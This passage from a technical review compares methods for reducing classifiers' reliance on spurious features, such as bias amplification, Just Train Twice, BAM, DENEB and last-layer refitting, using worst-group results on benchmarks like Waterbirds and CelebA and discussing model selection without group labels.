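| Standard | 0.6% / 100.0% | 38.0% / 99.3% | 20.0% / 97.3% | 21.7% / 95.1% |
| *Learning from Failure* | 1.1% / 100.0% | 39.5% / 97.9% | 30.4% / 83.5% | 39.9% / 83.5% |
| With BiasEnsemble | 0.7% / 100.0% | 34.2% / 90.5% | 40.1% / 71.6% | 63.1% / 48.4% |
| Editing | 91.3% / 96.6% | 62.5% / 98.9% | 59.0% / 96.9% | 58.3% / 91.5% |

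On the coloured digits, amplifying the first model's bias did not help. On Waterbirds, BiasEnsemble raised accuracy on conflicting images by 41 points but lowered it on aligned images by 47, to below chance. The final model seems to have learned to avoid the usual answer for each background instead of recognising birds. Mean accuracy over the two kinds of image was 55.7%, lower than the 58.4% for standard training.

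*Learning from Failure* had done better on BAR, whose original training set also lacked atypical images, but these results show that such gains are unreliable.

One response is to look for a second rule that fits the same training data. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train a first model in the standard way. They then train a second model to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled images from a different source. For two classes, the second model minimises

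$$\sum_{\text{training}} \ell\big(f_2(x), y\big) + \alpha \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} -\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)\big)$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that the two models give to "waterbird", and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the first model relies on the background and gives a gull in a forest a probability of 0.05. If the second model also gives it 0.05, the penalty is 2.35. If the second model gives it 0.95, the penalty is 0.10. To disagree on such pictures and still classify the training set correctly, the second model can use the bird.

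Like bias amplification, Pagliardini and colleagues' method uses a biased first model, but it doesn't need that model to make mistakes on the training set. They report that earlier methods, including *Learning from Failure*, fail when the spurious feature predicts the training labels perfectly. Their own method needs unlabelled images from a new source, in which the spurious feature doesn't reliably predict the class. On images like those in the training set, the two models ought to agree, so penalising agreement would work against the labels. The second model may also learn another spurious feature, so Pagliardini and colleagues suggest training several models and either averaging them or using some labelled examples from the new source to choose one.

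Seo and colleagues instead create the missing examples:

1. A model that handles both images and text lists keywords for every training image, such as "woman" or "glasses".
2. For each class, the method considers the keywords that make the class more likely and chooses the one that most reduces uncertainty about whether an image belongs to it. It excludes the name of the class.
3. An image editor that follows written instructions changes either the attribute or the class. From a picture of a young woman it makes a young man or an old woman.
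4. A classifier trains in the standard way on the original and edited images together.

The method correctly identified "woman" as the biased attribute for young faces and "man" for old ones. Without the second criterion in step 2, it chose "snacks" and "brazil", which occurred too rarely to matter. The improvement didn't depend on having more images. With a random sample of the enlarged Waterbirds set, the same size as the original set, mean accuracy over aligned and conflicting images was 74.1%, compared with 74.9% for the full enlarged set. Generating new pictures from captions, without editing the originals, gave only 62.0%.

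Editing can overcome the ambiguity in fully correlated data because it uses information from outside the dataset. The class name determines which feature to keep, and the pretrained models supply knowledge of what an old woman or a waterbird in a forest looks like. On Waterbirds, editing still left a 33-point gap between aligned and conflicting images.

### Mislabelled examples

A mislabeled common example looks much like a correctly labeled rare one. If someone labels a gull at sea as a landbird, a first model that relies on the background will classify it as a waterbird, so the image will enter the error set.

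The effect is large even when few labels are wrong. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 images are rare, and the first model gets 80% of the rare images and 4% of the common ones wrong. If 5% of the labels in each group are flipped and the model's predictions don't change, the images with flipped labels enter the error set whenever the model is right about the bird.

| Images | Number | In the error set |
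|---|---|---|
| Rare, correct label | 47.5 | 38.0 |
| Rare, wrong label | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Common, correct label | 902.5 | 36.1 |
| Common, wrong label | 47.5 | 45.6 |

The error set grows from 78 images to about 120, and the share of those images that come from rare subgroups falls from 51% to 32%. Mislabelled images now make up 38% of the set. If each image in the error set counts 20 times, mislabelled images receive 28% of the final model's training weight, although they are only 5% of the data.

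Making the first model more biased helps less when some labels are wrong. With error rates of 95% on rare images and 2% on common ones, the rare share of the error set would be 71% without label noise and 41% with it. Amplifying bias leaves fewer correctly labelled common images in the set, but the mislabelled ones remain because a more biased model's predictions are even more likely to differ from their labels.

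Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tested several methods after replacing 10% of the training labels with random ones. In their versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% of the images contradicted the pattern. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test data. The last row is their own method, DENEB.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BAR | BFFHQ |
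|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2% | 25.4% | 54.4% | 71.4% |
| *Learning from Failure* | 29.9% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 54.4% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 63.2% | 23.8% | 55.7% | 70.2% |
| DENEB | 91.8% | 26.1% | 62.3% | 75.2% |

*Learning from Failure* did worse than standard training on all four datasets. *Just Train Twice* still gained 24 points on the digits, so wrong labels don't always cancel the benefit. On the other datasets, it made little difference or did slightly worse.

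Cleaning the labels first doesn't solve the problem, because most cleaning methods discard examples that are hard to learn, and rare examples are hard to learn too. Ahn and Yun ran several of these methods, which removed nearly all of some 5,000 wrong labels but also many of the valuable conflicting examples. Giving the conflicting examples 50 times the normal weight beforehand preserved them, but that usually requires knowing which ones they are.

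DENEB therefore looks for rare examples without using their labels. After a short period of ordinary training, its first model trains only on the examples with low loss, which are mostly common and correctly labelled. The method then computes the entropy of the first model's prediction for each image:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With two classes, a confident prediction of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.06, and an uncertain one of 0.6 has 0.67. A mislabelled gull at sea still looks like an ordinary waterbird, so the prediction is confident and the image gets a low score. The final model trains on images drawn in proportion to their scores, with a loss that is robust to the remaining wrong labels.

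This method works only if the first model is uncertain when the bird and the background conflict. A model that used the background alone would confidently classify a gull in a forest as a landbird, and the entropy of that prediction would be as low as for a common image. The first model should therefore be biased but still respond somewhat to the core feature, whereas according to the argument for amplification, it should ignore that feature.

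### Slowly learned spurious features

Most methods that infer groups from a model's mistakes assume that the network learns the spurious feature well before the core one. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when the spurious feature takes longer to learn. The classes in its SpuCoSun dataset are four kinds of scene, such as recreational and residential. A diffusion model added an object to each scene, and 98.5% of the objects came from the category paired with that kind of scene.

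In the fast version, each category contained one kind of object, for example golf balls for sports equipment. In the slow version, each contained three, so sports equipment also included basketballs and tennis balls. The images were otherwise the same. In both versions, the network learned the objects before the scenes, and standard training failed on rare groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with settings chosen using group-labelled validation data.

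| Method | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.3% | 21.9% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| SPARE | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| EIIL | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Balancing the true groups | 69.9% | 64.4% |

SPARE infers groups from a network's outputs early in training, and EIIL infers them from a trained reference model. *Just Train Twice* came within a point of balancing with true group labels on the fast feature but was 14 points behind on the slow one, even though the slow feature did less harm under standard training.

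Joshi and colleagues explain that when the first model takes longer to learn the spurious feature, it also begins to learn the core feature. It then classifies some rare examples correctly, so the methods place them in the common group. The paper's measurements confirmed that this happened more often in the slow version, as Qiu and colleagues' experiments on features learned at the same time would suggest. EIIL did not lose accuracy, so the problem doesn't affect every way of inferring groups equally. Joshi and colleagues did not test a method that deliberately amplifies bias. Such a method might help here if it strengthened the network's use of the objects without also strengthening its use of the scenes.

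### More than one spurious feature

Real images can contain several misleading features. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that reducing a model's reliance on one often increases its reliance on another. In UrbanCars, one of their datasets, the task is to classify cars by type, and both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type. Each class has 4,000 training images, so class imbalance can't explain the errors.

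An error set can cause this. Suppose there are 2,000 images of cars, and the background and the object each fit the car in 95% of them, independently. The first model uses the background alone, so it misclassifies only the 100 images with an atypical background. The final model counts each of them 19 times.

| Background | Object | Images | Weight after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 1,805 | 1,805 |
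| Typical | Atypical | 95 | 95 |
| Atypical | Typical | 95 | 1,805 |
| Atypical | Atypical | 5 | 95 |

Typical and atypical backgrounds now have equal weight, so the background no longer predicts the type of car. The object still fits the car in 95% of the weighted data. The model may rely on the object even more than before, because the background no longer causes gradient starvation and the object is an easy feature to learn.

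Increasing the first model's bias towards the background would make this error set cleaner but would not add the images in which only the object is atypical. A first model that relied on both features might not add them either, because its predictions would be uncertain whenever the two disagreed and reliably wrong only on the five images in which both are atypical. This may partly explain why *Learning from Failure* did so badly on images in which only the object is atypical in Ciranni and colleagues' tests on UrbanCars.

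The difficulty also arises in methods without a biased first model. Li and colleagues found it in large pretrained models and in methods designed to combat spurious features. They proposed an alternative, Last Layer Ensemble, to mitigate several spurious features at once. *Peel, Don't Whack* points out that any practical set of corrections covers only some of the spurious features in real data, and that there has been no theory of when the effect occurs.

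Having several spurious features does not always make the problem worse. *MiMu* (2025) found that transformers' accuracy with two shortcuts was often between their accuracies with each alone, perhaps because a weak shortcut reduced reliance on a strong one. In Joshi and colleagues' tests on UrbanCars, *Just Train Twice* raised worst-group accuracy from 56.8% to 68.3%, though with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. SPARE reached 80.5%, close to the 82.7% from balancing all eight true groups. Inferred groups can therefore work with two spurious features if they separate the examples by both.

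## Choosing and comparing models with and without group labels

The fifth premise of the argument for amplifying bias is that engineers can tune *Just Train Twice* and BAM without group labels. If they can't, the methods lose much of their appeal, because engineers who have to label groups for validation could also use those labels to refit the last layer.

### Group labels in the validation set

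*Just Train Twice* and the main version of BAM do not train on group labels, but they use the validation set's group labels to choose settings and when to stop training.

Descriptions of the methods often leave this distinction unclear. In the results table of *Let Samples Speak*, Li and colleagues list *Just Train Twice* as using no group labels at all. Garg and colleagues list it as needing them for validation, and Liu and colleagues did use validation group labels to choose its settings.

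Without group labels, the obvious way to choose a model is by average validation accuracy. Li, Liu and Hu, citing Liu and colleagues and Idrissi and colleagues, report that worst-group accuracy drops by 10 to 25 points if training is stopped based on average accuracy. The average barely reflects rare groups. In CelebA, blond men are 0.9% of the photographs, so raising accuracy on them from 47% to 81% adds only 0.3 points to the average. *Just Train Twice* achieved that improvement but lost 7.6 points of average accuracy, so anyone selecting by the average would have kept the standard network.

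### Stopping where the classes differ least

Li, Liu and Hu propose a criterion that needs only class labels, which every validation set has. For *C* classes, they average the differences in accuracy over all pairs of classes:

$$\text{ClassDiff} = \frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big|\text{Acc}(i) - \text{Acc}(j)\big|$$

With two classes, ClassDiff is the gap between their accuracies. With three classes at 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy, the pairwise differences are 10, 20 and 10 points, so ClassDiff is their average, 13.3 points. They select the network from the epoch with the lowest ClassDiff.

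They prove that if no two groups differ in accuracy by more than ε, then ClassDiff is at most ε. This follows because a class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies. If all group accuracies lie in an interval of width ε, all class accuracies do too, so no two of them can differ by more than ε.

A low ClassDiff does not guarantee high worst-group accuracy. If a model gets 950 common examples right and 50 rare ones wrong in each of two classes, both classes have an accuracy of 95% and ClassDiff is zero, but worst-group accuracy is also zero. An untrained model that guesses at random also has a ClassDiff near zero.

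The problem also occurs outside invented data. Liu and colleagues' standard network misclassified more than a quarter of each rare group in the Waterbirds test set, yet its accuracies average 86.3% for landbirds and 84.5% for waterbirds, a gap of less than two points. A small ClassDiff therefore doesn't show that a model works well on rare groups. At most, it can help choose between epochs or settings of one method.

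### How well the criterion works

The results are good for that narrower purpose. Li, Liu and Hu trained both methods, and the table gives each method's worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation over three runs.

| Dataset | BAM, chosen with group labels | BAM, chosen by ClassDiff | *Just Train Twice*, chosen with group labels | *Just Train Twice*, chosen by ClassDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
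| Waterbirds | 89.2 ± 0.3% | 89.1 ± 0.2% | 86.8 ± 1.6% | 87.1 ± 0.2% |
| CelebA | 83.5 ± 0.9% | 80.1 ± 3.3% | 78.7 ± 1.2% | 75.4 ± 3.3% |
| MultiNLI | 71.2 ± 1.6% | 70.8 ± 1.5% | 68.1 ± 0.9% | 66.5 ± 0.6% |
| CivilComments | 79.3 ± 2.7% | 79.3 ± 2.7% | 77.7 ± 1.7% | 77.7 ± 1.7% |

On CivilComments, the two criteria give identical means and spreads, so they evidently selected the same networks. The only sizeable loss is on CelebA, where both methods drop by more than three points and vary much more between runs. Blond men are about 6% of blond people in the training set. If the validation set is similar, a 30-point change in accuracy on blond men changes accuracy on the blond class by less than two points, which other fluctuations can easily hide.

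Li, Liu and Hu also varied the sizes of classes and groups in two constructed datasets, in 108 experiments. They report that in every experiment, including those with equally large classes, ClassDiff fell as worst-group accuracy rose. They publish curves for a random selection of these runs but no correlation coefficients. The relationship may hold because the second stage gradually corrects a biased network. In that case, training would rarely pass through the state in the constructed example, where class accuracies are equal.

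The selection still used some group information. On Waterbirds the criterion fluctuated after about 30 epochs, when the network was no longer learning anything useful, and the researchers ignored epochs at which it jumped by more than 10 points. They also searched extra weights of 50 to 140 for photographs but 4 to 6 for text. These ranges are close to the values that Liu and colleagues had found with group labels, and an engineer with a new dataset would not have such values to start from.

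Validation may also require only a small number of group labels. Li, Liu and Hu varied how much of the Waterbirds validation set had group labels. BAM's worst-group accuracy was 89.8% with all 1,199 labels, 89.1% with a fifth of them, 88.4% with a tenth and 86.2% with a twentieth. The smallest sample has about 60 images, of which only six or seven show waterbirds on land. Choosing models with ClassDiff thus worked about as well as choosing them with 240 group labels. But unlike ClassDiff, group labelling requires someone to know which attribute to label.

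### Worst-class accuracy and inferred groups

Another option is to choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which Yang and colleagues found surprisingly effective across the 12 datasets in *Change is Hard*. This avoids a weakness of ClassDiff, which can favor a model that does equally badly on every class. For example, a network with 60% accuracy on both classes has a ClassDiff of zero, while one with 95% and 88% has a ClassDiff of seven points. The second is clearly better, and worst-class accuracy ranks it higher.

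Worst-class accuracy is also an upper limit on worst-group accuracy, since a class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies. The limit can be very loose. In the example with 50 rare examples per class, worst-class accuracy is 95% while worst-group accuracy is zero. If the validation set had equal numbers of examples from each group, the same model would score 50% on both classes, and the failure would be obvious. Balanced validation data can therefore replace group labels to some extent, though collecting it usually requires knowing the groups.

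Garg and colleagues try to measure performance within each class. They choose settings based on the lowest validation accuracy in any easy or hard branch of their tree-shaped network. All examples in a branch get the same predicted class, so a branch's accuracy is the share of its examples that belong to that class. This method needs no group labels at any point.

They then measured how well it ranked networks during training, using a rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy, where 1 means the same order:

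| Dataset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.71 |
| Digits with few eights (UMNIST) | 0.43 |

The weakest result comes from a dataset where eights are rare but easy to recognise. The first model already classifies many of them correctly, so the hard branch doesn't isolate them. So the criterion works least well when a biased model's mistakes do little to identify the rare group, which is also when an engineer would most need a warning.

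### BAM and *Just Train Twice* under equal conditions

Since Li, Liu and Hu ran both methods with both ways of choosing, their results allow a fair comparison. A difference between two averages means little if it is small compared with the variation between random seeds, the random starting points of the runs. With *n* runs of each method and standard deviations *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, the standard error of the difference is

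$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

With only three runs of each method, a difference should be nearly three standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

| Dataset | BAM's lead, with group labels | In standard errors | BAM's lead, by ClassDiff | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2.4 points | 2.5 | 2.0 points | 12 |
| CelebA | 4.8 points | 5.6 | 4.7 points | 1.7 |
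| MultiNLI | 3.1 points | 3.0 | 4.3 points | 4.6 |
| CivilComments | 1.6 points | 0.9 | 1.6 points | 0.9 |

BAM is reliably better on MultiNLI, and probably on Waterbirds and CelebA, where its lead is clear under one way of choosing models and the same size under the other. On CivilComments, the runs don't show which method is better. The CelebA lead is also weak evidence about the effect of amplification, because BAM's best first stage there lasted one epoch, too short for its extra variables to take effect.

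Two other methods in the same comparison, GEORGE and BPA, use no group labels and instead cluster examples by a network's features. GEORGE reached 76.2% on Waterbirds and 52.4% on CelebA, and BPA reached 71.4% and 82.5%. BAM with ClassDiff does far better than both on Waterbirds but slightly worse than BPA on CelebA.

### The effect of a stronger baseline

Besides seeds, results vary between papers because of how well the researchers trained the standard network from which a method starts. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports two versions of standard training. The stronger one trains for longer and, for images, varies the cropping more and flips pictures at random. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 77.9% before any correction for groups.

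Their method leaves the network's features fixed and replaces its last layer:

1. Draw a random subset of the validation set with equally many examples from each class.
2. Learn one prototype per class, a point in feature space that should lie near that class's examples.
3. Repeat with a new subset until there are 15 prototypes per class, and penalise each new prototype for resembling the earlier ones of its class.
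4. Classify a new input by its distance to the prototypes, and average the 15 answers.

For one member of this ensemble, with features *f*(*x*), prototypes *p<sub>k</sub>* and a scaled distance *D*, the probability of class *y* is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-D(f(x),\,p_y)}}{\sum_k e^{-D(f(x),\,p_k)}}$$

Different prototypes are meant to rely on different features, so that some still work for a group on which others fail. If group labels are available, step 1 balances the groups instead of the classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays.

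| Dataset | Standard | Stronger standard | Stronger, with class-balanced ensemble | Stronger, with group-balanced ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 ± 4.7% | 77.9 ± 3.0% | 94.1 ± 0.2% | 94.1 ± 0.4% |
| CelebA | 57.6 ± 0.8% | 66.5 ± 2.6% | 84.6 ± 0.8% | 90.3 ± 0.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 ± 2.3% | 66.5 ± 0.7% | 70.9 ± 0.8% | 75.3 ± 0.5% |
| CivilComments | 63.2 ± 1.2% | 69.4 ± 1.2% | 68.9 ± 0.6% | 70.8 ± 0.8% |
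| CheXpert | 41.7 ± 3.4% | 75.6 ± 0.4% | 76.8 ± 0.1% | 76.0 ± 0.3% |

The ensemble's gains over the stronger baseline on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI are many times larger than the variation between seeds. On CivilComments, the class-balanced ensemble adds nothing. On CheXpert, better standard training accounts for 33.9 of the 35.1 points between the first network and the class-balanced ensemble. That training also lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.4%, so part of the change may be a shift in the balance between healthy and ill patients.

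The X-ray results are an example of how a weak baseline can mislead. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li and colleagues used the same benchmark's groups and reported 31.2% for standard training, 60.4% for *Just Train Twice*, 70.2% for their own clustering method and 74.5% for group DRO. The other three methods look like large improvements over standard training, but all score below the 75.6% that To and colleagues got with a better-trained standard network.

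Group labels make no difference to the ensemble on Waterbirds, because the validation set has balanced backgrounds and balancing its classes also balances the groups. On CelebA, balancing the classes doesn't balance the groups, and using the labels adds 5.7 points. Much of the gain comes from fitting a new classifier to balanced data, whatever the type of classifier. With group-balanced data, an ordinary vote among three simple classifiers reached 92.1% on Waterbirds and 89.6% on CelebA, one or two points below the prototypes.

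The runs described as free of group labels may still depend on them. To and colleagues say they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and they mention no other rule for these runs. The effect is probably small on Waterbirds, where the result hardly changed with the settings. On Living17, a set of animal photographs whose test images show unfamiliar subtypes, worst-group accuracy ranged from 55.3% to 63.0% as one setting changed.

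Living17 tests what Yang and colleagues call attribute generalisation, in which the test data contains attribute values absent from training. They found that existing methods didn't clearly beat standard training on this kind of shift and helped little with attribute imbalance. The ensemble reached 63.0% on Living17, compared with 53.3% for the stronger baseline. It also raised worst-group accuracy on NICO++, which shows objects in unfamiliar surroundings, from 33.3% to 50.0%. Each NICO++ figure was the same in every run, which suggests that the worst group has only a handful of test images.

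### When a new last layer erases the differences

If the last layer is later refitted with group labels, the way the network was trained may hardly matter. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly. During training, it scores each example by how close its features lie to the average of its own class compared with that of the other class. It splits the examples into a lower-scoring and a higher-scoring half and penalises the network if its losses on the two differ. After training, it refits the last layer of several saved versions of the network on group-balanced validation data and keeps the best version.

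The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for three variants of the first stage.

| First stage | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the network being trained | 78.9 ± 3.6% | 90.3 ± 1.8% |
| Scores from a separate, frozen network | 69.0 ± 3.4% | 90.6 ± 1.0% |
| No penalty | 73.0 ± 1.0% | 90.7 ± 1.7% |

Refitting shrank the range across all four variants that Wang and colleagues tried from 12.2 points to 1.25, and on CivilComments from 10.0 points to 0.3. Differences that had looked substantial were then smaller than the variation between seeds.

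These variants did not include BAM or *Just Train Twice*, but the result is relevant to both. Once someone has refit the last layer using a few hundred group labels, a better way of finding rare examples may add little. The split in *ProME* identifies rare examples only crudely. It puts half of the training images in the low-scoring set, so on Waterbirds at most a tenth of that set can be rare, compared with almost half of the error set in *Just Train Twice*.

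Choosing which version of the network to refit mattered on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with a single saved version and between 89.3% and 89.9% when the researchers could choose from several. They ranked the refitted networks on the same validation data they had used to fit the last layers, so the ranking may favour some overfitting.

### Results by access to group labels

Wang and colleagues also sort published methods by their use of group labels. This table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

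| Use of group labels | Method | Mean worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard training | 59.1% |
| None | Cross-risk minimisation with group DRO | 83.1% |
| Choosing settings | *Just Train Twice* | 79.0% |
| Choosing settings | Automatic feature reweighting | 80.4% |
| Choosing settings | Correct-N-Contrast | 82.1% |
| Fitting the last layer | Deep feature reweighting | 83.8% |
| Fitting the last layer | *ProME* | 87.0% |
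| Every training example | Group DRO | 83.4% |

The scores come from the original papers, so training and tuning differ from row to row. Even so, cross-risk minimisation, which amplifies bias by changing labels, stands out for coming within 0.3 points of group DRO without group labels. Its results support the fifth premise more strongly than BAM's do, because it also infers groups for the validation data and can then choose a model by accuracy on the worst inferred group.

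Methods that don't amplify bias can also do well without group labels. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li and colleagues' clustering method learns a correction from unlabelled groups in the validation data and always keeps the model from the last epoch. The table compares it with BAM and Garg and colleagues' tree. All three start from a pretrained ResNet-50 for photographs, and the two tested on text use BERT. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

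| Method | Runs | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAM with ClassDiff | 3 | 89.1% / 91.4% | 80.1% / 88.4% | 70.8% / 80.3% |
| Clustering | 10 | 91.1% / 95.7% | 84.3% / 88.7% | 73.1% / 80.4% |
| Tree | 5 | 88.0% / 92.8% | 86.1% / 88.4% | – |

On Waterbirds, the clustering method leads BAM by nine standard errors and loses 1.6 points of average accuracy compared with standard training, while BAM loses 5.9. Its leads on CelebA and MultiNLI are less certain, at just over two standard errors. On CelebA, the tree leads BAM by about three standard errors, and all three methods lose about seven points of average accuracy.

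The clustering method also works with a small vision transformer, raising worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 67.1% to 89.1%. When Li and colleagues trained a network to predict gender in CelebA, with hair colour as the spurious attribute, standard training already reached 90.6%. Their method raised that by 1.9 points but lowered average accuracy by 2.8 points.

Labels on the training data still help on the harder datasets. Park and colleagues add a term to group DRO's loss that rewards the classifier for using differences between classes and penalises it for using differences between groups of the same class. Under their assumptions, the worst-group error is

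$$E = \Phi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}S - \tfrac{1}{2}C\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *S* and *C* measure how strongly the classifier relies on the spurious and core directions in feature space. With *C* = 3, reducing *S* from 1 to 0 lowers the error from 16% to 7%.

Their method reached 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA and 76.8% on MultiNLI, with average accuracies of 92.1%, 92.7% and 80.4%. In the same table, group DRO scored 78.6% on Waterbirds, below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues had obtained. The method's 12.6-point lead there therefore depends on a weak baseline. On CelebA another method tied with theirs, and on MultiNLI the lead over group DRO was only 0.8 points, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7.

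The advantage was clearer on a version of Colored MNIST with one group missing from training, where Park and colleagues' method reached 59.6 ± 1.0%, compared with 44.1 ± 6.2% for group DRO. To test the method without group labels, they used groups inferred by EIIL. Average accuracy was 72.6 ± 5.5%, compared with 68.2 ± 7.0% for EIIL with group DRO, but this difference is smaller than either result's ± value.

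Average accuracies from different papers also may not be comparable. Standard training on Waterbirds has an average accuracy of 84.1% in the benchmark used by both Park and colleagues and To and colleagues, but 97.3% in Liu and colleagues' paper. The benchmark's figure is probably lower because it counts all test images equally instead of weighting the groups by their training shares. A method can therefore raise the unweighted average while lowering the weighted one.

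### Tests outside the usual benchmarks

Garg and colleagues ran several methods on two less commonly used datasets, giving each method the same amount of tuning. One dataset consists of photographs of skin lesions, in which some benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them but no malignant ones do. They measured performance as the probability that a network scores a malignant lesion higher than a benign one, where 0.5 is chance.

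| Method | All lesions | Lesions without a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.957 | 0.922 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 0.892 | 0.862 |
| EIIL | 0.958 | 0.921 |
| Group DRO | 0.933 | 0.923 |
| Tree | 0.959 | 0.924 |

*Just Train Twice* did worse than standard training by 0.065 on all lesions, with a standard deviation of only 0.005, even though its settings were chosen using group labels. The training set had no malignant lesions with patches, so the method could only give extra weight to other mistakes, such as malignant lesions that look harmless. The figures for standard training and group DRO come from an earlier paper, but Garg and colleagues ran EIIL and Correct-N-Contrast themselves, and both also beat *Just Train Twice* by a wide margin.

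In the other dataset, the task is to classify whether a digit is below five, with 95% of the eights removed from training. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 93.9%, *Just Train Twice* 92.2% and the tree 93.7%, all within about two standard deviations of one another. The rare group was not hard to classify, so the methods that searched for it had little to correct.
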